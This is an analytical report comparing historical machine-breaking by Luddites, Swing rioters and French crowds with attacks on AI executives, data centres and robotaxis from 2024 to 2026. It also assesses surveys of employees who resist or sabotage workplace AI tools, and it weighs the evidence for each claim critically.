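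The flying shuttle took longer to reach the same towns. Yorkshire weavers began using it soon after 1760, but after the riot at Trowbridge in 1792 it made so little progress in Wiltshire that most weavers there had never seen one by 1803. A Bradford-on-Avon clothier named Hill had opened a factory at Malmesbury in 1790, well away from the cloth towns, to use machinery without interference. In Leicester, according to Horn, an attack in 1787 seems to have discouraged mechanised spinning for a generation.

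Workers who kept machines out of their own town could still lose their trade to competitors elsewhere who used them. Hobsbawm repeats a claim that fear of the weavers kept Norwich employers from introducing machines. But Griffin describes how competition from Yorkshire, where firms had more capital and more machines, put East Anglia's cloth industry almost completely out of business.

Hobsbawm considers the farm labourers of 1830 the most successful machine-breakers. Many farmers tried to repair or replace their threshing machines, and some suffered arson attacks as a result. Griffin writes that the machines did not return to general use in many districts until the start of the 1840s. Horn puts the delay at a generation or more across most of southern England. Neither counts the machines in use, so the shorter delay of ten years is the safer figure.

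Caprettini and Voth's 2017 discussion paper seemed to offer better evidence. Its abstract reported that in areas affected by the Swing riots "technology adoption and patenting rates slowed down for decades thereafter". That sentence is missing from the abstracts of their December 2019 version and their 2020 article, and the introduction to the 2019 version doesn't mention the finding either. None of these passages explains why. Without a published analysis behind it, the claim is too weak to rely on.

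It would also be difficult to prove that the riots slowed patenting, because they were concentrated in the farming counties of the south and east, where patenting might have fallen behind the industrial north anyway. A convincing test would need to compare similar farming districts with and without riots, before and after 1830.

### Employers who disliked the machines

Employers who never much wanted the machines could also have caused the delays after riots. Hobsbawm concedes that nobody can determine how much of the delay was due to workers and how much to the employers' own "latent or passive Luddism". In 1830 some farmers helped crowds destroy their threshing machines, which Cobbett thought unprofitable. A riot that removed every machine in a district at once may have suited employers who had bought theirs only to keep up with competitors.

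Manufacturers could be just as divided. In 1802, not all of the smaller Wiltshire clothiers supported measures that would help their wealthier rivals. In 1834, E. C. Tufnell accused many cotton masters of encouraging workers to strike against the first manufacturers who enlarged their spinning mules.

Hobsbawm still gives the workers an important share of the credit, because they acted first. Threshing machines had been spreading for twenty years before 1830, so dislike alone was probably not enough to make farmers give them up. In Yorkshire, by contrast, the owners of the large mills were determined to use shearing frames, and Horn considers the croppers' success in stopping them in 1812 short-lived. Machine-breaking probably worked best where employers had little to lose by giving in.

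### Political reform

The Luddites did not get the legal protection they wanted. Parliament instead repealed the old apprenticeship laws in 1814 and ended the power of local officials to set wages.

The Swing riots may have had more political effect, although most of the rioters could not vote. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck compared the number of riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency with its result in the 1831 election, which was fought largely over whether to reform Parliament. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform. Aidt and Franck argue that voters who had experienced the violence at first hand became more willing to accept reform. Parliament passed the Reform Act in 1832.

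The study is evidence about unrest in general. It can't show that machine-breaking in particular changed votes, because most Swing incidents were not attacks on threshing machines. Local support for reform may also explain part of the result, since riots spread more readily into parishes that had petitioned Parliament. The reform did not give the labourers the vote.

Labourers did get some land to rent. Griffin cites the historian Jeremy Burchardt, who dates the effective start of the allotment movement to late 1830, when the riots prompted many landowners to set aside plots for them.

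### Troops, hangings and transportation

The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Portugal and Spain in 1808. In early 1812 Parliament also raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (DJangi, 2025) recounts that the following January a court at York sentenced seventeen Luddites to hang. Executed Today's *1831* notes that three Luddites were executed that month for the murder of William Horsfall, a capital crime even without the new law. Horn counts more than thirty Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813.

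After the Swing riots, courts across the country probably passed 252 death sentences. The authorities executed 19 people, about one in thirteen of those sentenced to death, and they transported 505 and imprisoned 644. Caprettini and Voth attribute all 252 death sentences to a special commission, but Griffin counts 227 from the special commissions, which were temporary courts in five counties, and says the authorities carried out only five of these.

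It is unclear how many of the 19 died for breaking machines. Horn says nine, but this is hard to reconcile with Griffin's statement that the maximum penalty for the first threshing-machine breakers was seven years' transportation. Some crowds broke machines and also committed arson, which was a capital crime.

The authorities killed far more people than the crowds did. Horn cites George Rudé's estimate that crowds killed no more than a dozen people in more than twenty major riots and demonstrations in England between 1736 and 1848, while the courts hanged 118 and soldiers killed 630. Many of these events had nothing to do with machines.

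### Why the attacks stopped

Troops best explain why some outbreaks ended so quickly. In 1816 the government stationed soldiers throughout Norfolk and Suffolk and offered rewards for information. Griffin points out that machine-breaking then continued only in Essex, which had neither. In late November 1830, troops, mounted volunteers and special constables largely suppressed collective protests in Wiltshire in less than a week. Soldiers were less effective in Nottinghamshire, where the Luddites formed smaller groups and attacked outlying villages.

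The harshest sentences came too late to explain why these outbreaks ended. The York court sat about nine months after the main attacks in Yorkshire, and the special commissions met when the collective riots in their counties were over. Executions might still have discouraged later attacks, but the record is unimpressive:

| Outbreak | Punishment | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Wiltshire weavers, 1726–27 | A free pardon for the one Wiltshire prisoner | New riots in the depression of 1738 |
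| Wiltshire weavers, 1738 | Three executions | Many more riots, not all about the cloth trade |
| Luddites, 1811–12 | More than 30 executions | Smaller waves of frame-breaking until early 1817 |
| East Anglian riots, 1816 | Seven executions for the riots at Ely, Littleport and Downham | New riots in the depression of 1822 |
| East Anglian riots, 1822 | Two executions, and prison for most others | A few attacks that year and a major wave in 1830 |
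| Swing riots, 1830–31 | 19 executions and 505 transportations | Arson and strikes, but few attacks on machines |

The Wiltshire weavers rioted again after a pardon and the East Anglian labourers after seven hangings, each time during a depression. This suggests that the state of trade mattered more than the previous punishment, though there might have been more riots without the executions.

Light punishment may have encouraged more attacks. In October 1830 a court in Kent gave the first Swing machine-breakers only four days in jail, partly because a magistrate feared reprisals. Griffin thinks workers elsewhere took this as approval, and attacks soon spread beyond the gang's own area. But in the 1726–27 dispute, the arrest of several weavers set off a new round of violence after the government had promised to help the weavers.

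Concessions seem to have worked when employers kept to them. The Nottinghamshire attacks largely stopped while the hosiers' agreement of 1811 held, though the short summer nights may have helped too. Randall and the historian Edwina Newman found that raising wages and poor relief in advance helped moderate the protests in north-west Wiltshire in 1830. Concessions made after a riot were riskier because they could encourage people in the next parish, as the news from the Norwich fair apparently did.

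Better trade is the hardest explanation to test. The large outbreaks came during slumps, but harvests, troops and wage agreements often changed in the same months as trade. Britain withdrew the Orders in Council in June 1812, for example, after the main Luddite attacks were over.

Attacks also fell when there was little left to break, as in the small workshops of Yorkshire by April 1812. Griffin gives the same reason for the rarity of attacks on threshing machines in the years after Swing. Judged only by the number of attacks, this would look like successful deterrence, even though the machine-breakers had got what they wanted.

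### England and revolutionary France

Horn argues that repression mattered most for its effect on employers. English manufacturers kept investing in machines because they trusted the state to protect them. French manufacturers lost that trust in 1789, when machine-breaking became part of a revolution.

The French authorities punished machine-breakers. In Rouen, the militia killed five rioters in July 1789, and six people were later hanged for a riot in August. But crowds in and around the city destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies that year. In nearby Yvetot, a town commission looking for ways to employ the poor recommended moving from cotton to linen, which needed no new machinery.

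In Troyes, in Champagne, a crowd murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, on 9 September 1789. Food was the main grievance, but placards had also accused him of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, even though the ban would put at least 800 people out of work. Several large textile firms dropped their plans to buy new machines, and others concentrated on weaving expensive cotton cloth by hand.

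Horn compares two inventors to show the difference. Jacques Sauvade used water power to make forks and other metal goods in Saint-Étienne, a centre of the French metal trades. In September 1789 local craftsmen dismantled his machines and burned his workshop. He eventually moved the business to Mirecourt, far to the north-east, where metalworkers accepted machines. James Hargreaves, the inventor of the spinning jenny, also moved after crowds in Lancashire destroyed his machines, but he chose Nottinghamshire, a county already known for frame-breaking. Horn takes this as a sign that English manufacturers felt safe. But Hargreaves moved in the 1760s, decades before the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, so the troops can't explain his choice.

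In a shorter essay published by Saylor Academy, Horn concludes that the French crowds "largely got what they wanted", while English machine-breaking sped up the changes it was meant to prevent. The second claim is overstated. Horn's own article lists places in England where attacks delayed machines for years, and the spread of machinery elsewhere does not show that the attacks sped it up.

Other historians doubt the first claim. Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel thought workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle to machines in France. Some of Horn's evidence also comes from people with a reason to blame the rioters. The Troyes manufacturers who described the danger in 1791 were asking the National Assembly for money, and Sauvade was seeking compensation.

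War and shortages are strong alternative explanations for France's slow mechanisation after 1792, and Horn accepts that they held back investment under Napoleon. But they can't explain the ban in Troyes, which came the day after the mayor's murder and more than two years before the war began.

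## Who has attacked AI companies, data centres and robots, and why?

None of the people who attacked AI companies, their executives or their data centres between 2024 and September 2026 appears to have acted after losing a job to AI. Anarchist groups claimed most of the attacks in Europe, citing war, surveillance and environmental damage. In the United States, one suspect allegedly feared that AI would cause human extinction, and whoever shot at a councillor's home in Indianapolis apparently objected to data centres. The case closest to an ordinary labour dispute was a warehouse fire in California, where prosecutors allege a grievance about pay.

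Many of the attackers are anonymous, and the evidence for their motives comes from notes, graffiti and claims of responsibility, which give the motive the writers want the public to believe. The account below of the named American suspects rests largely on prosecutors' allegations.

### Executives

The best-documented attack took place in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. At about 4 a.m., someone set fire to an outside gate at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Police arrested him there.

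Federal prosecutors accuse Moreno-Gama of both acts and allege that he came from Texas to kill Altman. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found a document on him entitled "Your Last Warning". In it he allegedly argued against AI, called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, listed names and addresses, admitted trying to kill Altman, and asked others to join his movement. Prosecutors mention no accomplice in their summary.

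His stated motive was fear of extinction. The court documents that Fortune quotes mention "our impending extinction", and he had allegedly made the same argument online before the attack. Job loss does not seem to have played a part. Russell Lundberg, a professor of security studies, writes in the HSToday article *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* that nobody has identified any personal stake.

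Mental illness may have mattered too. At a hearing in July 2026, his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, one of the charges against him, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. If the lawyer is right, the writings are still evidence of what he feared, but illness might better explain why he acted when many others with the same fear have not.

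Moreno-Gama may also have been imitating Luigi Mangione, who killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. CBS News' *Luigi Mangione pleads guilty in federal case* reports that Mangione has since admitted the shooting. Months before the attack on Altman's home, Moreno-Gama reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview. Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) treats this as a sign that Mangione inspired him. If so, this contagion differed from that of 1830, when news of riots travelled mainly by word of mouth between neighbouring villages. Moreno-Gama would have been copying a stranger in another city whose grievance had nothing to do with AI.

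Many people sympathised with the killing of Thompson. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, cites a poll from the week after the killing in which 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called it at least somewhat acceptable. Some online comments about the attack on Altman's home were also approving. But answering a poll or posting a comment takes almost no effort or risk, whereas the villagers of Nottinghamshire protected the Luddites for months while troops searched for them.

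Two days after the attack on Altman's home, police arrested two more people over a shot allegedly fired towards the same property. The suspected offence was negligent discharge of a gun, so the shot may not have been an attack on Altman.

### Local officials

At about 12.45 am on 6 April 2026, gunfire woke Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. Someone had fired 13 rounds into his home and left a "No Data Centers" note under the doormat. Less than a week earlier, Gibson had supported a data centre in his district, where residents were already protesting about its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood.

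The main evidence of motive, the note and the timing, suggests a grievance about local costs rather than lost jobs. It doesn't establish whether one person or several took part. Lundberg adds that the shooter might have been angry about utility bills and satisfied if the project stopped, or might have had a broader conviction that would persist even if it did.

Other local officials have received threats, and residents have been arrested at public meetings, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). The arrests should not count as attacks, because many followed protests or defiance of officials at meetings, and most opposition to data centres is lawful. According to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, most violent rhetoric about data centres threatens the facilities themselves, but activists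 often direct vitriolic campaigns at local officials.

*Beyond Misuse* suggests that target displacement could put such officials at risk. As executives hire more guards, attackers may turn to people who are easier to reach, such as a councillor with a public address and no security. This is plausible in general, but the Indianapolis attack is weak evidence for it. The Yorkshire Luddites turned on mill owners after failing to take William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, whereas nothing suggests that Gibson's attacker had tried a harder target first. A simpler explanation is that the attacker chose Gibson for publicly backing the project.

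### Offices and research sites

Late on 15 September 2026, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at the Montreal offices of Mila, an AI research institute. The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) reports that police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby. Wilkins' *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026) reports that they later released her without conditions. Someone also vandalised a nearby building belonging to an AI company.

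The police described damage to windows and walls but no search or theft inside, so the headline on Wilkins's article goes further than their account. The attack was probably organised sabotage, because ten people are unlikely to have arrived at the same office near midnight by chance. The graffiti included the words "burn the data centers", but the slogan is weak evidence of motive, because people who fear for their jobs, the climate or the survival of humanity could all have written it.

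Anarchists claimed responsibility for an attack in early April 2026 on the construction site of a new technology centre at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, Italy. They denounced the links between technology, research and war. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) includes the attack in a timeline of anti-technology violence published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT).

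### Data centres and their power supply

The clearest European attack on AI itself was at Meudon in France, where Equinix was building an "Artificial Intelligence Campus" at its data centre. An insurrectionary anarchist cell set fire to the construction site in November 2025. In claiming responsibility, the cell accused Equinix of helping the arms industry develop AI for surveillance, border control and the war in Gaza.

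Two months later, an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and AI's energy-intensive data centres. Lubrano attributes at least 13 attacks to the network since 2011. In 2024 it sabotaged the power supply of Tesla's factory at Grünheide, near Berlin. Production stopped for several days, and 12,000 workers, who were not part of the protest, had to leave the building. Tesla estimated the damage at several hundred million euros.

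Attacks on electricity are much less precise than most of the Luddites' attacks. When the Luddites at Bulwell spared the standard frames, the hosier could tell exactly which practice they objected to. In Berlin, most of the people who lost power had no connection with data centres. The same was true at Cannes in 2025, where an attack during the film festival affected about 160,000 homes, although the claim of responsibility also mentioned local technology factories.

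Some cases have only a weak connection with AI. On the night of 6–7 April 2026, anarchists allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges, in central France, that supplied arms factories. Their complaint was about war and technology in general. Lubrano also discusses the saboteurs who disrupted travel for some 800,000 people by attacking French railways during the 2024 Olympics. They called the Games a testing ground for mass policing, which Lubrano thinks could refer to AI surveillance. That reading is possible, but a count that included the railway sabotage would cover much more than attacks on AI.

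Unemployment may have contributed to an attack in Nepal in 2025, when demonstrators set fire to the Satungal data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. The Soufan Center (2025) lists high unemployment, inequality and corruption among the concerns behind protests in Nepal and elsewhere. However, the data centre was not used for AI, and nobody appears to have blamed it for taking jobs.

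### Robotaxis

In the best-known attacks on robotaxis, a crowd burned an empty Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations, and people burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. Neither incident began as a dispute about drivers' jobs, though robotaxis would be an obvious target for displaced workers because drivers can see the vehicle that might replace them.

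In New York, taxi and rideshare drivers opposed robotaxis through their union, which has 28,000 members. The state withdrew a proposal to allow the vehicles, and the city let a testing permit lapse. Lundberg presents this as evidence that an organisation with a working political channel usually prevents violence. The drivers' restraint would be stronger evidence if robotaxis had already taken many of their fares, but the vehicles were still being tested, so drivers had few to attack and had probably lost little work.

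### A warehouse fire over pay

In April 2026 a fire at a Kimberly-Clark distribution warehouse in Ontario, California, caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Federal prosecutors allege that Chamel Abdulkarim, who worked there for the logistics company NFI Industries, started it while complaining about wages to followers on Instagram. Prosecutors also allege that he texted a co-worker, "all you had to do was pay us enough to live", and that he compared what he had done to the killing of Thompson.

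Abdulkarim did not mention AI. *Beyond Misuse* still treats the fire as a possible template for future attacks, because warehouse workers are highly exposed to automation. That exposure is a reason to watch the sector, but it doesn't show that automation was his motive. On the evidence so far, the fire should be counted as sabotage over pay, not as an attack on AI.

Of all the recent cases, this one most resembles what Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot", since the alleged target was an employer's valuable property and the grievance was about wages. But a lone worker who burns down the workplace gives the employer no chance to make an offer, whereas the Nottinghamshire knitters usually named a price and left frames alone when a hosier agreed to pay it.

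### How many attackers resemble displaced workers?

These are the main incidents from November 2025 to September 2026. The two Californian entries with a named suspect describe allegations.

| Date | Target | Attackers | Stated or apparent motive | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Data centre site, Meudon | Anarchist cell | Surveillance and war | Not part of the stated motive |
| January 2026 | Power cables, Berlin | Vulkangruppe | Fossil fuels and AI's use of power | Not part of the stated motive |
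| 6 April 2026 | Councillor's home, Indianapolis | Unknown | Opposition to data centres | Unknown |
| 6–7 April 2026 | Power supply to arms factories, Bourges | Anarchist cell | Technology's links with war | Not part of the stated motive |
| 7 April 2026 | University technology centre, Pisa | Anarchist cell | Research's links with war | Not part of the stated motive |
| April 2026 | Warehouse, Ontario, California | One employee | Low pay | No sign of it |
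| 10 April 2026 | Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | One man | Fear of human extinction | No sign of it |
| April 2026 | Shot towards Altman's home | Two suspects | Unknown, possibly an accident | Unknown |
| 15 September 2026 | Two AI offices, Montreal | About ten people | Unclear, with a slogan against data centres | Unknown |

None of the nine attacks was clearly carried out by a displaced worker, and only one involved a grievance about work. Anarchists claimed responsibility for four, and also gave ecological reasons for one of those. One suspect allegedly acted out of fear of human extinction, and another attack was apparently about burdens on the local community. The motive for the other two is unclear.

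Nine incidents are too few to estimate proportions, and they are not a random sample. The European cases come from Lubrano's timeline, which he compiled to illustrate anti-technology violence, so it favours groups that announce their ideology. Workers who quietly damage their employer's AI systems would not appear in it. The members of the anarchist cells are anonymous, and some could have lost work without mentioning it.

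Fear for jobs is much more common in threats than in attacks. The Soufan Center found in a 2025 survey of online hostility to data centres that calls to destroy the centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common narratives. It identified hundreds of posts with threatening language, but the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that these were a small fraction of the wider discussion. We can't tell from anonymous posts whether the writers had lost jobs, only that they expected readers to find the argument persuasive.

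Machine-breaking crowds also included people whose jobs were safe, such as the colliers who joined attacks on cotton mills in 1812. But those crowds formed around workers in dispute over pay or machines. The European attacks on AI have no such group at their centre. CLODO, which attacked French computer companies and made no wage demands, is a closer precedent than the Luddites.

The motive may also affect how long the violence lasts. Lundberg argues that anger over a job or a neighbourhood has a natural limit because the person wants something they could get, while someone who believes a technology will end the human species has no such limit. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent bombs to scientists and others for 17 years and killed three people because he opposed industrial society. The worry about severity is reasonable, but it is based on very few people. CLODO's attacks stopped after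 about three years, even though computers were still in use.

### The ideologies

Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, finds it mainly in three milieus:

- Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as a means for states and a "techno-elite" to control people.
- Eco-extremists want to defend wild nature against industrial civilisation. The best-known network, Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 and has claimed 48 attacks in total, but has been less active recently.
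- Eco-fascists combine environmental ideas with those of the far right. Lubrano links them to attacks on telephone masts in several countries.

According to Lubrano, these people all believe that technology is a single system, or "mega-machine", that threatens people's livelihoods, identity and survival. Believers attack infrastructure in the hope of bringing the system down, and individuals partly to set an example. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example".

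On 3 April 2026, police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old man whom they accuse of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. He allegedly ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers that promoted a return to pre-industrial life. Most of those followers presumably never consider violence, so their number indicates how widely such ideas can spread rather than how many people might carry out attacks.

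Lubrano thinks the Indianapolis and San Francisco cases show that people outside the three milieus, with no ties to any particular ideology or network, can also commit this kind of violence. Including them makes the category wider but less useful for prediction. A resident who objects to one building and an anarchist who wants to end industrial civilisation may choose similar targets, but different things would make them stop.

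### Why would anger at AI turn into violence?

*Beyond Misuse* offers the most complete theory, which divides grievances about AI into three groups. Economic grievances include job losses, concentrated wealth and the local effects of data centres. Political grievances concern surveillance, military use and governments' failure to regulate AI. Personal grievances range from isolation to direct harm, such as a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

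The article's main idea is an "accountability gap". When an AI system contributes to a dismissal or a refused benefit, the decision may have passed through so many people and programs that nobody seems responsible for it. Angry people may then attack whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a councillor or a data centre. A framework knitter in 1811, by contrast, usually knew which hosier had cut his pay.

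The two attacks that open the article don't illustrate this well. Gibson had supported the data centre, and Altman runs one of the companies whose work Moreno-Gama allegedly feared. Both attackers seem to have had a clear idea of who was responsible. The accountability gap might matter more for people harmed by a particular automated decision, but none of the attackers above is known to be one of them.

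A more basic objection is that hundreds of millions of people have the worries the theory describes, yet by the article's own count "less than a handful" of alleged attackers had acted on AI-related grievances. The article replies that such grievances are necessary for the violence but not sufficient, and that other processes of radicalisation determine who acts. This answers the charge that the theory predicts mass violence, but it also limits the theory's use in forecasting, because a condition that so many people meet does little to narrow down who will attack.

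Evidence from other technologies suggests that people may also commit sabotage over harms that are not real. In 2020, people destroyed about 90 telephone masts in the United Kingdom after false claims spread online that 5G signals were linked to COVID-19. *Beyond Misuse* calls this the closest parallel to the attacks it expects on AI infrastructure. A forecaster who tracked only actual job losses could not anticipate such attacks.

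### Counting the attacks

According to Lubrano, there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and existing databases often file them under other headings. Many researchers have classified even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. *Beyond Misuse* bases its theory on historical analogies and press reports and does not test it on a dataset, so it does not fill this gap.

The figures it cites from other research illustrate the difficulty. One dataset lists 194 terrorist incidents against American infrastructure between 1970 and mid-2025, while another figure, attributed to the same research, is 163 direct attacks on the power grid in 2022 alone. Both can be right only if they count different things, and the second probably includes many incidents with no terrorist motive. Neither figure counts attacks on AI, so neither can serve as a base rate for them.

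Lubrano describes a quiet escalation over recent years, but the available figures can't confirm it. In the Europol data he cites, left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. These are shares of a changing total, they include attacks unrelated to technology, and they fell before rising. News coverage could also make a steady level of sabotage look like an increase, since the attack on Altman's home drew attention to a kind of incident that journalists had often ignored.

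In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, McCabe (2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence with the way earlier terrorist causes emerged. This comparison may be more informative than a trend line because there are so few incidents to count.

### One movement or several?

Researchers agree that no single organisation is behind the attacks, but they disagree about how closely related the incidents are. The Counter Extremism Project warns that the shooting in Indianapolis and the attack on Altman's home do not establish a unified movement. Lubrano sees some coordination but thinks it would be misleading to describe a coordinated international campaign. He argues that separate groups are converging on similar targets. Lundberg connects the incidents most closely, calling them "pieces of one familiar pattern". He worries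 mainly that an organised movement might in future take up grievances that are now scattered, as he believes anarchists and communists did after industrialisation.

American law enforcement agencies have begun to use a common label, "anti-technology extremists". More than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports use the term, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. A shared label may help agencies compare cases, but it can also make unrelated incidents look like a movement.

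The evidence for an organised movement is stronger in Europe. The Vulkangruppe has carried out attacks for more than a decade, and anarchist cells publish their reasons in similar terms. In spring 2025, anarchist blogs published a call to attack Tesla, and attacks followed on its dealerships in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin and Dresden. This looks like organised sabotage across borders. However, many people were protesting against Elon Musk's role in the American government at the time, and some of the attackers may have had no link with the blogs.

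Little connects the incidents in the United States except their timing. The shots in Indianapolis came four days before the attack in San Francisco, but prosecutors do not mention them in their account of Moreno-Gama, and his alleged reasons were different. The clearest link is Mangione. Moreno-Gama and Abdulkarim both allegedly invoked the killing of Thompson, though Moreno-Gama feared human extinction and Abdulkarim wanted better pay. Violence may therefore be spreading by example between people with different causes, which a forecast that tracks only hostility to AI would miss.

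## Are employees sabotaging AI at work?

Some employees probably are, but far fewer than the 29% in the most widely quoted survey. That figure includes people who used a chatbot their employer had not approved, which breaks a rule but is not an attack on the employer's AI. Answers to narrower questions suggest that perhaps a few per cent of employees lie about AI tools or do bad work on purpose to discredit them. In experiments, workers hold back knowledge that could train an AI system to do their jobs. There is little evidence that they damage anything, and no sign in the surveys that they coordinate.

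### The Writer survey

The 29% comes from a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision), and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. According to Writer's press release, they questioned 1,200 executives and 1,200 other employees in the United States and Europe between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. Among the non-executives, 29% admitted "sabotaging their company's AI strategy". Among Gen Z employees, born since the late 1990s, 44% did.

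Self-described saboteurs cited fear for their jobs most often, but only by a small margin. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, reports that 30% gave this reason, while 28% cited security risks, 26% felt that AI diminished their value or creativity, and 26% blamed a badly executed company strategy. Since 29% of employees reported some kind of sabotage, only about 9% of all employees both reported it and cited fear for their jobs.

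Writer used the word "sabotage" very broadly. Its press release gives the examples of entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds skipping AI training and ignoring company guidelines. Wilkins adds using poor AI output without fixing it in *Gen Z Sabotaging AI at Work So It Won’t Take Their Job*. Angelo also mentions employees who tampered with performance reviews or deliberately did poor work to make AI look less effective.

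Sabotage usually means deliberate damage or obstruction, and only tampering and deliberately poor work clearly fit that definition. Employees who use unapproved chatbots usually want to use AI, but not the version their employer bought. Keith Kirkpatrick, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks they are making up for gaps in the approved tools. Leaking company data can do serious harm, but it is more likely to result from carelessness than from a grudge.

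Writer's press release doesn't give the wording of the question, which would help settle what the 29% means. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. Writer lists this as an example of sabotage, yet more people had done it than admitted to sabotage, so the 29% can't be a simple count of everyone who had done something on the list. Perhaps the question asked about intent, which would make the figure more meaningful, or perhaps some respondents didn't think of what they had done as sabotage.

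### How many would count as saboteurs?

The previous year's survey, Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), covers 800 American employees questioned in December 2024. Of these, 31% said they were sabotaging their company's AI strategy. In the same survey, 27% had entered company information into an unapproved tool, 20% were using tools their employer didn't permit, and 16% hadn't reported an AI security leak they knew about.

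The report then groups four other behaviours, stating that "1 out of 10 workers" were tampering with performance metrics, deliberately generating poor output, refusing to use AI or refusing AI training. This could mean that a tenth of workers did each of these things, or that a tenth did at least one. On the first reading, between 10% and 20% tampered with metrics or produced poor output, depending on how many did both. On the second, the share could be anything from almost none to 10%. The combined range of about 0 to 20% is too wide to be a useful estimate. The press release for the 2026 survey gives no separate figures for these behaviours.

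The follow-up question in 2024 was why people were "working against" their company's AI strategy, which could mean anything from damaging data to grumbling in meetings.

The employees Writer surveyed all used generative AI at work already, so the sample left out anyone who refused it completely. The 2024 and 2026 samples both came from the same six office functions, including finance, sales and customer support, so neither is good evidence about warehouse workers, drivers or programmers. The Gen Z figure is based on fewer people than the headline suggests. If Gen Z made up a fifth of the employees, as it did of the whole sample, there were about 240 of them, and sampling error alone would be about six percentage points either way.

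EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares the 44% with 41% a year earlier, but the comparison is weak evidence of an increase. The difference is within the sampling error, the earlier survey covered only the United States, and Writer's 2025 report in one place attributes the 41% to millennials and Gen Z together. Among all employees, the share fell from 31% to 29%.

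Writer had a commercial interest in an alarming result because it sells approved AI tools with central controls. The survey also served as publicity. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* quotes a Writer executive praising the firm for "driving lead velocity" (a faster flow of potential customers) and reports more than 100 media appearances. This doesn't make the answers false, but it gives Writer a reason to describe rule-breaking as sabotage.

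### Other surveys

Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software, surveyed 1,005 American workers in June 2026. It reported that half were "resisting" AI tools, but this half included people who described themselves as "wait-and-see". Only 15% said they avoided new AI tools unless required to use them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*, described the same half as "actively resisting", which overstates what they said.

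In this survey too, many workers (45%) said that fear of becoming replaceable had made them less willing to use AI. But when hesitant workers named their main barrier, fewer chose concern about losing their role (18%) than distrust of the tool's output (24%) or a preference for their existing way of working (19%).

The survey with the clearest questions is Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), which covers 918 American workers in the same month. It gives separate figures for specific behaviours:

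- 45% had done a task by hand although AI was available or encouraged.
- 17% had put off using AI for as long as possible.
- 14% had talked others out of using it.
- 5% had claimed that a tool "didn't work" to avoid using it.

The last of these is the closest to sabotage, because it gives the employer false information about the tool, though it may often have been an excuse to avoid a chore. Five per cent is about 46 people, so a few careless answers could noticeably change the figure, even though Omni Calculator had already removed 43 respondents who failed an attention check. On the other hand, some people who had sabotaged something would not admit it in a survey.

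Reported rates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the same survey, 4% of respondents said they had falsely claimed to use AI when this was one item in a list of ways of pushing back, but 10% said so when asked about it separately. Software Finder found 13% with a similar question.

| Survey | Respondents | Headline figure | Closest item to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer, December 2024 | 800 US employees who used AI | 31% "sabotaging" | About 1 in 10, for tampering, poor output or refusal |
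| Writer, 2025–26 | 1,200 US and European employees who used AI | 29% "sabotaging" | No separate figure in the press release |
| Software Finder, June 2026 | 1,005 US workers | 50% "resisting" | 13% pretended to use AI |
| Omni Calculator, June 2026 | 918 US workers | 26% secretly avoided AI | 5% falsely said a tool didn't work |

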